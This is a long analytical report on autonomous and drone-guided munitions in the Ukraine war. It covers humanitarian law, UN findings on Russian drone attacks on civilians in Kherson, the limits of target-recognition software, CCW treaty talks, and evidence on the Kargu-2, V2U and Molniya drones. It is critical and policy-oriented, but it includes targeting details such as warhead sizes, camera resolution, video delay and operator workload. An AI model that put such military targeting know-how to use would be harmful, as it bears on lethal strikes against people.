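Defenders must also, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and move civilians away from military objectives. Former residents of Russian-held towns on the river told the UN commission that Russian soldiers operated drones from homes, hospitals and schools. An attacker may strike a house from which a crew is flying drones, but must still consider the civilians nearby, even if the defender has breached its obligations.

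A small warhead has its strongest legal advantage under the rule that attackers must take all feasible precautions to choose weapons that reduce harm to civilians. If a 400-gram warhead flown through a window can kill a drone crew, a glide bomb with 200 kilograms of explosive is very hard to justify. If the crew is in a deep basement, the small warhead may fail, and the commander then has to decide whether the target justifies the harm a larger weapon would do to civilians nearby.

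### Attacks on civilians in Kherson

Precise weapons can also make it easier to attack civilians on purpose. For a May 2025 paper, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people from Kherson and the surrounding area and examined over 300 videos, geolocating 124 of them. It found attacks in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. Russian drone pilots had chased people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus. Some waited for a car to stop and its doors to open before dropping the explosive.

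Most of the aircraft were commercial quadcopters that Russian units had turned into bomber drones. A smaller number were single-use drones that exploded on impact, and these became more common during 2025. All had cameras, and pilots flew them remotely. Most attacks took place in daylight, with no soldiers or military equipment at the scene. The commission concluded from the videos that the pilots could see their targets were civilians and meant to hit them. Telegram channels linked to the units posted the footage and declared in captions that any vehicle in a "red zone" was a legitimate target.

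The commission found that Russian forces had committed the war crime of attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder. It also found that the attacks' primary purpose was to spread terror, and that publishing videos of the victims was a separate war crime.

By October 2025, when the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported to the UN General Assembly, the area had grown to more than 300 kilometres of river and coast in three regions. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and more than 2,000 injured since July 2024. The commission described several drones attacking one house. The first pierced the roof and the second dropped an explosive through the hole, while others hovered to keep people from fighting the fire. The head of one ambulance service said that drones had hit most of its vehicles and that one had lasted 12 days after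 being repaired.

In May the commission said that the attacks might amount to forcible transfer of the population. In October it concluded that they did, and that they were part of a coordinated policy. It also tried to check Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas, but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and received no answers from Russia.

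These findings matter to the argument about human control because a person chose every target, usually with a clear view of it. Neither a working video link nor a rule requiring human approval will stop someone who wants to kill civilians. Letting software choose the targets would not necessarily have protected civilians better, since the same commanders would have decided what it should attack. The cameras helped investigators prove intent. If software had chosen the targets, prosecutors would have had to look for intent in its settings and orders.

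### What a camera and software can recognise

CounterVortex reports that Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, has said humanitarian law applies to drones however sophisticated or autonomous they become. If a program finds soldiers, either the program or a person would therefore have to make sure that those the law protects are not attacked.

Target recognition has improved quickly, but the published claims cover only finding a target, not judging a person's condition. ZIR's module, for example, recognises infantry, but a surrendering soldier, an unconscious soldier and a medic all look like infantry.

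| What the attacker needs to know | What a camera may show | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Is he surrendering? | Raised hands, a white cloth, no rifle in his hands | Whether he means it, or is shielding his face |
| Is he too badly hurt to fight? | A man lying still, blood, a missing limb | Whether he is unconscious, asleep, hiding or dead |
| Is he a medic? | A red cross, a stretcher | Whether medicine is his only job |
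| Is he a civilian? | Clothing, age, what he is carrying | Why he is there |

Raised hands are probably the easiest of these for software to recognize, since programs that estimate the position of a person's limbs work well on clear pictures. But there is no single signal of surrender. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles guidance on proving war crimes, lists different signs for ships and aircraft, such as a ship lowering its flag or an aircraft waggling its wings. On land, a man with a broken arm cannot raise both hands. A thermal camera might distinguish a living man from one who died many hours ago, but not a wounded man from a healthy one keeping still so that the drone will pass.

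The red cross identifies medics, but the law protects them because of their work, even if they don't wear the emblem. Software trained to spare the emblem would fail to recognize a medic whose armband is covered in mud. It might also spare an ammunition truck whose crew had unlawfully painted a cross on it. Medics have reason to doubt that the emblem helps, because Russian pilots in Kherson attacked ambulances despite their visible markings.

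The picture is worst in the final seconds. With the simple camera from the earlier example, 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, a raised forearm about ten centimetres across fills one pixel at 32 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, the munition covers that distance in just over a second. If the video reaches the pilot two to three seconds late, as CSIS reports for some systems, the munition explodes before the pilot sees that image. A pilot who hovers first, or checks with a reconnaissance drone's zoom lens, can see far more.

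Software on board the munition does not have a remote pilot's delay. In principle it could detect raised hands and steer away when a pilot no longer could, and this is the best humanitarian argument for giving it some control over the dive. But armies have so far bought the technology mainly to complete attacks after the link fails, when the operator cannot call off the attack even if another drone shows that the target has surrendered.

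Such software is also hard to use well because surrenders are rare. Suppose that one in 100 soldiers approached by munitions is trying to surrender, and that the software detects 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, and rather generous for a shelled trench. Among 10,000 soldiers, the software would correctly flag 90, wrongly flag 495 and miss ten. Only about 15 percent of its warnings would be genuine, so tired crews might start to ignore them. Yet missing a surrender is the worse error, because it can kill a soldier whom the law protects, whereas a false warning delays or prevents a strike. A warning would be a useful reason to look again, but crews should never treat the absence of one as proof that a soldier is still fighting.

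A weapons review under Article 36 should examine these issues before an army adopts the munition. The inability to recognise surrender does not make a weapon unlawful, since artillery shells cannot recognise it either. A gunner who fires at an active trench and kills a man who raised his hands a moment earlier has broken no rule if he could not have known of the surrender. A mode in which software searches for people and attacks them with nobody watching is harder to defend, because the army would have removed the person who could have noticed a surrender.

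Reviewers would need separate error rates for surrendering, wounded and medical personnel, measured at realistic distances and under netting, rather than one figure for "infantry". They would also have to decide when to repeat the review, because an army that retrains its recognition software every month may change which people the munition attacks without changing its hardware.

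## Whether existing law is enough or new rules are needed

No weapons treaty specifically covers autonomous weapon systems. Governments agree that humanitarian law applies to them, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. They disagree about whether general rules, written with human attackers in mind, are enough for a munition that picks its own target. Russia, the United States and Turkey have opposed a new binding treaty. The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and a large group of states want one, and the ICRC wants it to forbid machines from selecting people as targets.

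### The case for relying on existing law

Those who think existing law is enough argue that humanitarian law regulates what people do with weapons, so it already covers every use of an autonomous one. On this view, a commander who sends a munition to attack armoured vehicles in a certain two-kilometre square during the next twenty minutes has still made the decision to attack, only earlier, by choosing a type of target, an area and a time. If the square contains farm machinery that the software is likely to mistake for armour, the commander may not send the munition. The law has never required anyone to watch the moment of impact, and neither gunners nor crews that launch a Harpy to hunt for radars do so.

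According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate accepted the phrases "human judgment" and "control" in a report by government experts at a meeting in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The delegate did so on the understanding that the phrases created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. The delegate added that each state would review new weapons under its own obligations, which for Turkey do not include Additional Protocol I because it never joined. The delegate also wanted it on record that nothing in the report limited legitimate research or industry. Turkey exports armed drones, so it has a commercial interest in that point, though this doesn't make its reading of the law wrong.

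Supporters also argue that better guidance may spare civilians. A 2018 United States working paper for the Geneva talks listed automated target identification and self-destruct mechanisms among the technologies that could reduce civilian harm. The argument is more convincing for a tank on a road near a village than for a trench in open country, where the software would mainly have to spare surrendering and wounded soldiers. Supporters can fairly reply that human control doesn't guarantee civilians' safety either, since human pilots flew the drones that hunted civilians in Kherson.

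The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons would not work, partly because autonomy would arrive in small steps and partly because some states would ignore the ban. Both predictions look reasonable today. A munition that marks a soldier on a screen and needs an operator's approval to strike may need only a software update to strike without it, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. States may also decide to leave a ban that their rivals never joined. Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because they feared a Russian attack.

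### US Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the best-known attempt to manage autonomous weapons without a treaty. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and released a new version on 25 January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not approve each target. Leaving the term undefined suits the Pentagon because the same policy can cover both a missile defence system that must react in seconds and a munition that circles for an hour. It also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a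 particular weapon breaks the policy.

The directive's procedural requirements are firmer. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt its operator for new instructions. Some autonomous weapons, such as defences against incoming missiles, are exempt from the senior review, but only if they target objects rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

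The 2023 version was apparently still current in 2026. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) cites it as the governing text, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argues for updating its definitions. The Pentagon can make such changes without asking Congress or any other country, so the text gives opposing soldiers very little assurance.

### The case for new rules

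Since 2021, the ICRC has argued for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict well enough, and a ban on those that target people. States could keep other autonomous weapons if they limited the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, and made sure that a person could supervise it and step in.

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, helps explain these limits by looking at older autonomous weapons that caused less concern. Defences against incoming shells and missiles attack simple targets in the sky. Their operators sit nearby, so they know what is happening around the weapon and can switch it off. A munition that searches a tree line ten kilometres away for things resembling soldiers has neither simple targets nor an operator nearby.

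The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. It would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile (the description its software searches for) otherwise represents a person. The first phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The parallel fits because such a system, like a mine, would kill whoever triggers it without anyone deciding at the time that this person is a lawful target.

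For soldiers in trenches, the ICRC's main concern is that autonomous attacks on people could kill those the law already protects, namely the wounded, the sick and those surrendering. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such attacks would not carry a significant risk of doing so. It also warns that they could breach the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A munition that attacks every human shape in a trench until none is moving would come very close to breaching that rule, whatever its commander intended.

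The strongest objection to a separate rule is that artillery barrages also kill surrendering soldiers, and nobody proposes to ban howitzers. But a gunner fires at a place where someone has recently seen the enemy, and the shell lands within about a minute. A searching munition may strike half an hour after launch, when the fighting has stopped and only the wounded are left. A strict time limit would reduce this difference but not remove it, because the munition also targets individuals whom a shell would probably miss.

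### Dignity, accountability and spread

Some opponents would object to machine-selected killing even if the software made no mistakes. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls them "morally repugnant". The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that in August 2026 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line that the world was dangerously close to crossing.

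The argument from dignity works better when it is about the attacker than when it is about the victim. If an army requires a person to choose each victim, that person can refuse. It is difficult to say how much dignity a soldier has when he is killed by a shell, and he may care far more about staying alive than about who selected him.

The accountability argument depends on what a commander knew. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests show 3 percent of the people a munition attacks will be surrendering or incapacitated, and a commander sends enough munitions to attack 200 people. About six of them will be people the law protects from attack. The commander did not want any of those six to die and could not have predicted who they would be. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that knowing the error rate amounts to criminal knowledge or intent. The state would still be responsible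 for any violation, but it might not be possible to convict any individual.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, concludes in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Its opponents reply that the law already places duties on states and individuals, and that the person responsible is easy to identify when a commander knows a weapon's error rate and attacks anyway. Both sides therefore need to know the error rate. If an army never measures it, the commander can plead ignorance, so an obligation to test how often the weapon misidentifies surrendering and wounded people would probably do more for accountability than a general statement that humans remain responsible.

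The risk that these weapons will spread is an argument for new rules. The ICRC expects that other states and armed groups would buy, modify or misuse anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and that police might use them, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. Guidance modules are already cheap enough to make this plausible, and at least one recognises infantry. A treaty could discourage governments and large firms from developing such products, but it would do less to stop a group from fitting downloaded recognition software to a commercial quadcopter.

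### One munition sent against a trench

The proposals have quite different effects on the same aircraft, depending on what its software selects.

| How the munition gets its target | Existing law | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator marks a dugout entrance, and terminal guidance finishes the flight | Lawful if the operator has properly checked the target | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Not covered |
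| Software selects armoured vehicles around the trench | Lawful if the commander can expect it to hit only lawful targets | Autonomous, so senior officials review it twice | Allowed within limits |
| Software selects soldiers in the trench | No specific ban, but hard to reconcile with the duty to spare the wounded and surrendering | Autonomous, so senior officials review it twice | Banned |

The first row depends on a description of autonomous weapons that the Geneva experts agreed on in September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description still covers a system that chooses within a category of targets. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, is a group that the attackers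 have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. This implies that the description does not cover an attack on a dugout entrance that the operator has marked.

That distinction leaves a loophole in the third row. A commander could name the platoon in a trench as the target, let the software choose which men to attack, and argue that the weapon isn't autonomous because people identified the platoon. The directive contains similar wording about target groups. But the software would be searching an area for human shapes and could not distinguish a member of the platoon from a medic who had crawled in from the next trench. The better reading is that the software is choosing within a category, but the drafters of any new rule would be wise to settle this in the text.

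The description also depends on what a system *can* do. In den Bosch said that the experts had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A munition with a setting that lets it search for soldiers might therefore count as autonomous even when its operator marks every target. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, raises a related problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated", whereas the agreed text covers components "operating together". A reconnaissance drone that finds a trench, a computer that ranks the people in it and an FPV drone that attacks could together form one autonomous weapon. Sari points out that states might then have to conduct weapons reviews of sensors that nobody thinks of as weapons.

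The ICRC proposal in the second row would let software attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and military radars. It warns that a bus might carry soldiers for a while and then go back to carrying civilians. This limit would greatly affect Ukraine and Russia. Software could attack an armoured carrier bringing infantry to a trench, but not a civilian van bringing them water and ammunition, even on a road that only the army uses. Earlier drafts in Geneva contained the restriction, but the experts later removed it.

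The ICRC's wording would allow an autonomous attack on an armoured carrier with eight soldiers inside, because the target profile represents a vehicle. Critics may find this arbitrary, but it at least gives the soldiers a way to surrender, since software that detects armour should ignore a man who has left the vehicle with his hands up.

A program that looks for dugout entrances is harder to classify, because its target profile represents a hole in the ground, but the only reason to attack the hole is to kill whoever is inside. A ban that didn't cover such programs would still allow the most obvious way to use autonomous munitions against entrenched infantry.

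### Thirteen years of diplomacy

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 they agreed fairly easily on the general principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) treats this agreement as a turning point in the debate.

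The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and its members have supported resolutions on autonomous weapons by wide margins. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the first resolution and four voted against it, and a year later 166 supported a second. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). These resolutions are not legally binding, and voting for one does not commit a state to signing a treaty.

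From 2023 the experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said so, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, though critics thought the United States and Russia had badly weakened it. Guterres had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, but by September it was clear that there would not be one.

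Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a binding protocol. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days spread over two years. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference took up the question in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026) openly favours a treaty in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, but the account of the conference's last days is precise about the wording.

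| Stage | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Later that night | Produce an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
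| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegates reportedly had no instructions allowing them to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

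The decision of 21 November gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up the text. States will decide only after that whether it should bind them, JURIST reports. The mandate is in the conference's final document (draft: CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

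Thöni's point is valid but minor. The experts now have to write the instrument itself, not just elements of one. But Russia and the United States can still reject any sentence in it, and in 2028 they can again refuse to make it binding.

### A rule about people, and whether it must bind

The two sides disagree less about unpredictable weapons than their speeches suggest. The experts' mid-2026 draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC called this essential, while Turkey accepted it as a restatement of duties states already have. A commander deciding whether to launch would reach much the same answer under either reading.

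The two sides are much further apart on weapons that target people. The September text contains no ban on autonomous weapons that do so, and the ICRC wrote in August that this omission, together with the loss of the limit to military objectives by nature, significantly undermined the whole set of elements. States that rely on existing law see no reason to ban outright something that a careful commander might occasionally do lawfully. Such cases probably exist. For example, a munition that searches one trench for five minutes during an assault might break no rule if nobody inside is trying to surrender. The case for a separate ban is that the commander can seldom know whether these conditions hold, and that a simple prohibition is much easier to teach and enforce than a case-by-case judgement about who may be lying wounded under a net.

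Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Nonbinding rules could still give armies shared definitions and testing standards, and the United States might accept them. But a government could drop them as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite its directive, and probably would if it were losing a war.

States that want a binding ban can also negotiate one outside the CCW, without the countries that object, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties led many governments to destroy their stockpiles. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both armies in Ukraine have fired cluster munitions at each other's trenches, including some that the United States supplied.

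## Who decides to strike when the operator's link is cut

Onboard guidance lets a munition finish its attack after jamming has cut the link, but an operator who notices a mistake after that can no longer stop it. How serious this is depends on how long the munition flies unwatched and how much a person had decided before the video feed was lost.

### One dugout, attacked three ways

Suppose a reconnaissance crew has watched two soldiers carry ammunition into a dugout, and a commander wants to attack it with a small munition.

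| | Pilot steers to impact | Terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the target | The reconnaissance crew and the pilot | The same people; the pilot marks the entrance in the video | Software, using target types and an area that people set before launch |
| Who can call off the attack | The pilot | The pilot while the link holds, then nobody | An operator if there is a link, otherwise nobody |
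| What happens if the link fails | The drone usually misses | The drone flies on to the marked point | The attack continues |
| Last human look at the target | Two or three seconds before impact, if the video is slow | Seconds to most of a minute before impact | Perhaps none |

The "operator" is usually a team. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, one FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The pilot mostly confirms that the target on the screen is the one the commander meant. With terminal guidance, they have all done their jobs before the software takes over. If the weapon is autonomous, the commander instead approves a search, and the weapon can then strike a dugout that none of them has seen.

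The last two columns are less distinct than they look. Some modules use target recognition to find a target again after losing sight of it. If the pilot marks one soldier, who then ducks behind a log, and the software locks onto another soldier a few metres away, the software has chosen whom to attack, probably without the pilot ever finding out.

### How much can change after the last look

A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. The last column below assumes a working link with a three-second video delay, the upper end of the range that CSIS reported in 2025.

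| Distance when the pilot marks the target | Flight time left | How far a man can walk in that time | Time left to see a change and call off the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.6 s | 5 m | Under 1 s |
| 250 m | 9 s | 13 m | 6 s |
| 500 m | 18 s | 25 m | 15 s |
| 1,000 m | 36 s | 50 m | 33 s |

At 100 metres, losing the link hardly affects the decision, because a person needs about a second just to react and the pilot has already committed to the attack by marking the target. At 1,000 metres, a working link gives the pilot half a minute to change his mind, so losing it matters a great deal. A munition flying at half the speed takes twice as long to arrive.

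In eighteen seconds, a man can come out of the dugout with his hands up, or two soldiers can drag a casualty inside. A tracker fixed on the entrance will not respond to either event. If the pilot marked a walking soldier instead, the tracker will keep following him after he drops his rifle.

A pilot who loses the link cannot recall the munition, just as a gunner has never been able to recall a shell. A shell fired from ten kilometres away is in the air for roughly as long as a loitering munition takes to reach its target after locking on at 1,000 metres. A short unwatched dive at a target the pilot has just seen is therefore not a new kind of legal problem, and the pilot may well have better information than the gunner.

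An autonomous search is different because it takes much longer. A munition launched from 20 kilometres away takes 12 minutes to arrive, long enough for a person to walk a kilometre. A commander who draws a box on a map therefore has to know who is inside it and who is within a kilometre of its edge. If the munition then circles for half an hour, that margin grows to about 3.5 kilometres, which in eastern Ukraine will often include a village.

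### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The best-known claim that a machine has chosen a human target comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish support, broke out of Tripoli and drove back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter munition weighing about seven kilograms. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the ICRC, reproduces the passage.

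The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had attacked while out of contact with its operator. It joined the weapons with "or", which leaves open which one hit whom. A munition "programmed to attack" without a link could be using terminal guidance or searching for targets, although the panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests a search.

An article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reproduces, made the evidence look stronger by reporting that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result. In the panel's text, those words directly follow a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and describe losses of those systems. The Verge was otherwise careful, quoting Jack McDonald of King's College London, who thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range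 missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Another analyst, Zachary Kallenborn, thought the panel's report "heavily implies" autonomous use.

The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had reason to deny it, but just as much reason to exaggerate when it advertised machine-learning software that worked against "vehicle, person etc." In its promotional videos, an operator selected the target and the drone carried out only the dive.

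There is decent evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, but very weak evidence that one chose a person to attack. Even if one did, the episode would show little about trenches, because the men in question were retreating along roads.

### The V2U and the drones at Zaporizhzhia

The evidence on Russia's V2U is better because Ukraine has recovered wreckage. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (June 2025) relayed a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) that this winged munition can search for and select targets by itself. It carries a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, and Russia has reportedly flown it in groups of two to about six.

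Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. She relies on Ukrainian technical analysis, which found that V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, and on reports that they chose targets and used visual markings to fly as a group. She adds that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

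Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that, according to HUR, a pilot can also fly the V2U like an FPV. This conflicts with the strongest part of Bondar's case, the missing radio. Perhaps Russia builds more than one version, or fits a radio only for some missions.

If a drone has no radio, nobody could have chosen a target or called off the attack in flight. But the drone may not have chosen between targets either, since it could have used the same camera and computer to fly to a spot that someone picked before launch. To find out, investigators would need to know what the software was trained to look for.

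On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap winged Russian drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts examined wreckage from that attack and others. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen flying together was transmitting. The computer was not encrypted, and its code showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. The experts think that someone programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it picked the final target by itself.

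Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the station, and that the debris killed the three. If so, the software may have chosen a propane tank and then missed it. Bondar told the newspaper that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. The code seems better evidence, since the chips are sold for many purposes. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that Nvidia does not sell the chips in Russia but resellers offer them.

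Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Only Ukrainian investigators have described the code, and TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* found no independent confirmation of how Ukraine classifies the V2U. Still, the physical evidence from several crashes is consistent, and Ukraine let outsiders see some of it, so Russia has more likely than not used drones that pick their own final target. Nobody has published similar evidence of a drone choosing soldiers in a trench.

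### A test on a Swedish range

The machine's role is much clearer in a test in Sweden in January 2026. Мартищенко reports that a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA, running software from the Swedish company Scaleout, flew over a snow-covered range and detected several objects. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew the drone to it and dropped an explosive. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never intervened.

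People had also drawn the map that the drone used, as Amir (2026) notes in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A commander would keep some control over such a weapon this way, by choosing the area and the kinds of target and letting the software pick among the targets it finds there.

The test shows that software small enough for a light drone can search for, rank and attack vehicles. It shows much less about combat, because an armoured vehicle on snow is about as easy to see as a ground target can be, and everyone knew the area contained no civilians, surrendering soldiers or wounded. Nothing went wrong, so the test also could not show whether the standby pilot would have noticed a bad choice in time. The organisers could have tested this by putting a decoy ambulance on the range and measuring how often he stopped the attack.

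### Who authorises strikes in late 2026

Most attacks still need a person to choose the target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, who agreed that nobody relied on weapons that navigate, search, select and strike on their own. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Walrus said both sides had the capability but did not use it widely, and expected wider use within 18 months. Another developer, called Jack, said fully independent systems were "extremely difficult to make reliable at scale".

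Ukraine's Ministry of Defence is automating more of the flight while keeping an operator in control at the end. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of drones. The drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each one for the last few minutes. They carry cargo, and the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system. The same arrangement would suit attack drones and would leave the choice of target to the operator, provided that the link works near the target, where jamming is often worst.

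Ukraine is also testing weapons that would not need this last step. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in the summer that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those attacks were known by late August. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

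CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia's V2U coming closest, but later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements appear to contradict each other, but they can both be true if they set different standards. CSIS uses end-to-end autonomy to mean that a weapon receives a goal and then works out its own route, finds its target and decides how to attack it. The Pentagon's much less demanding definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that it select and attack targets by itself. A drone that flies a programmed route and then picks a propane tank as its target easily meets the Pentagon's definition, as did the Harpy in the 1980s.

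The lower standard is the one that matters to soldiers under attack, because it makes little difference to a wounded soldier whether the munition planned its own route. By that standard, a few autonomous weapons are probably in combat use already, mostly Russian and mostly against objects, while nearly all strikes on infantry still start with a person looking at a screen. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could be operating on a battlefield within a few years.

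CSIS also argues that decisions are moving from the munition to the software that combines video from many drones and assigns tasks to crews. If that software also ranks targets, a pilot may steer a munition by hand all the way to a dugout that the software selected.

### How much a person's approval is worth

Requiring a person to approve each target helps only if that person can tell a good target from a bad one and has time to refuse. The first limit is image quality. With the simple camera described earlier, a man's shoulders span less than one pixel at 250 metres, so a pilot who marks him from there cannot see whether he is armed, let alone wounded, and the pilot must rely on what the reconnaissance crew reported. In such an attack the reconnaissance crew, which has the better camera, holds most of the real control, and an army that wants to keep that control should make sure the crew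 can stop the strike.

The operator's time is the next limit, particularly when one person handles several munitions. If ten arrive within the same minute, the operator has six seconds for each. Spacing them two minutes apart allows two minutes for each but stretches the attack to twenty minutes. The drones in the Ukrainian cargo system take off one after another, which would help, but a commander trying to overwhelm a position would prefer them all to arrive at once.

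*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) tested how many missiles one person can supervise. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. Those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost track of the situation. Performance tended to fall once people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

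The figure of twelve gives little support to the claim that one operator can control ten Warmates, because the sailors were matching missiles to targets that someone else had already identified. They did not have to study live video and decide whether a man lying in a trench was taking cover or dying. If that judgment takes 30 seconds per munition, an operator who should be busy less than 70 percent of the time can handle about one decision every 43 seconds.

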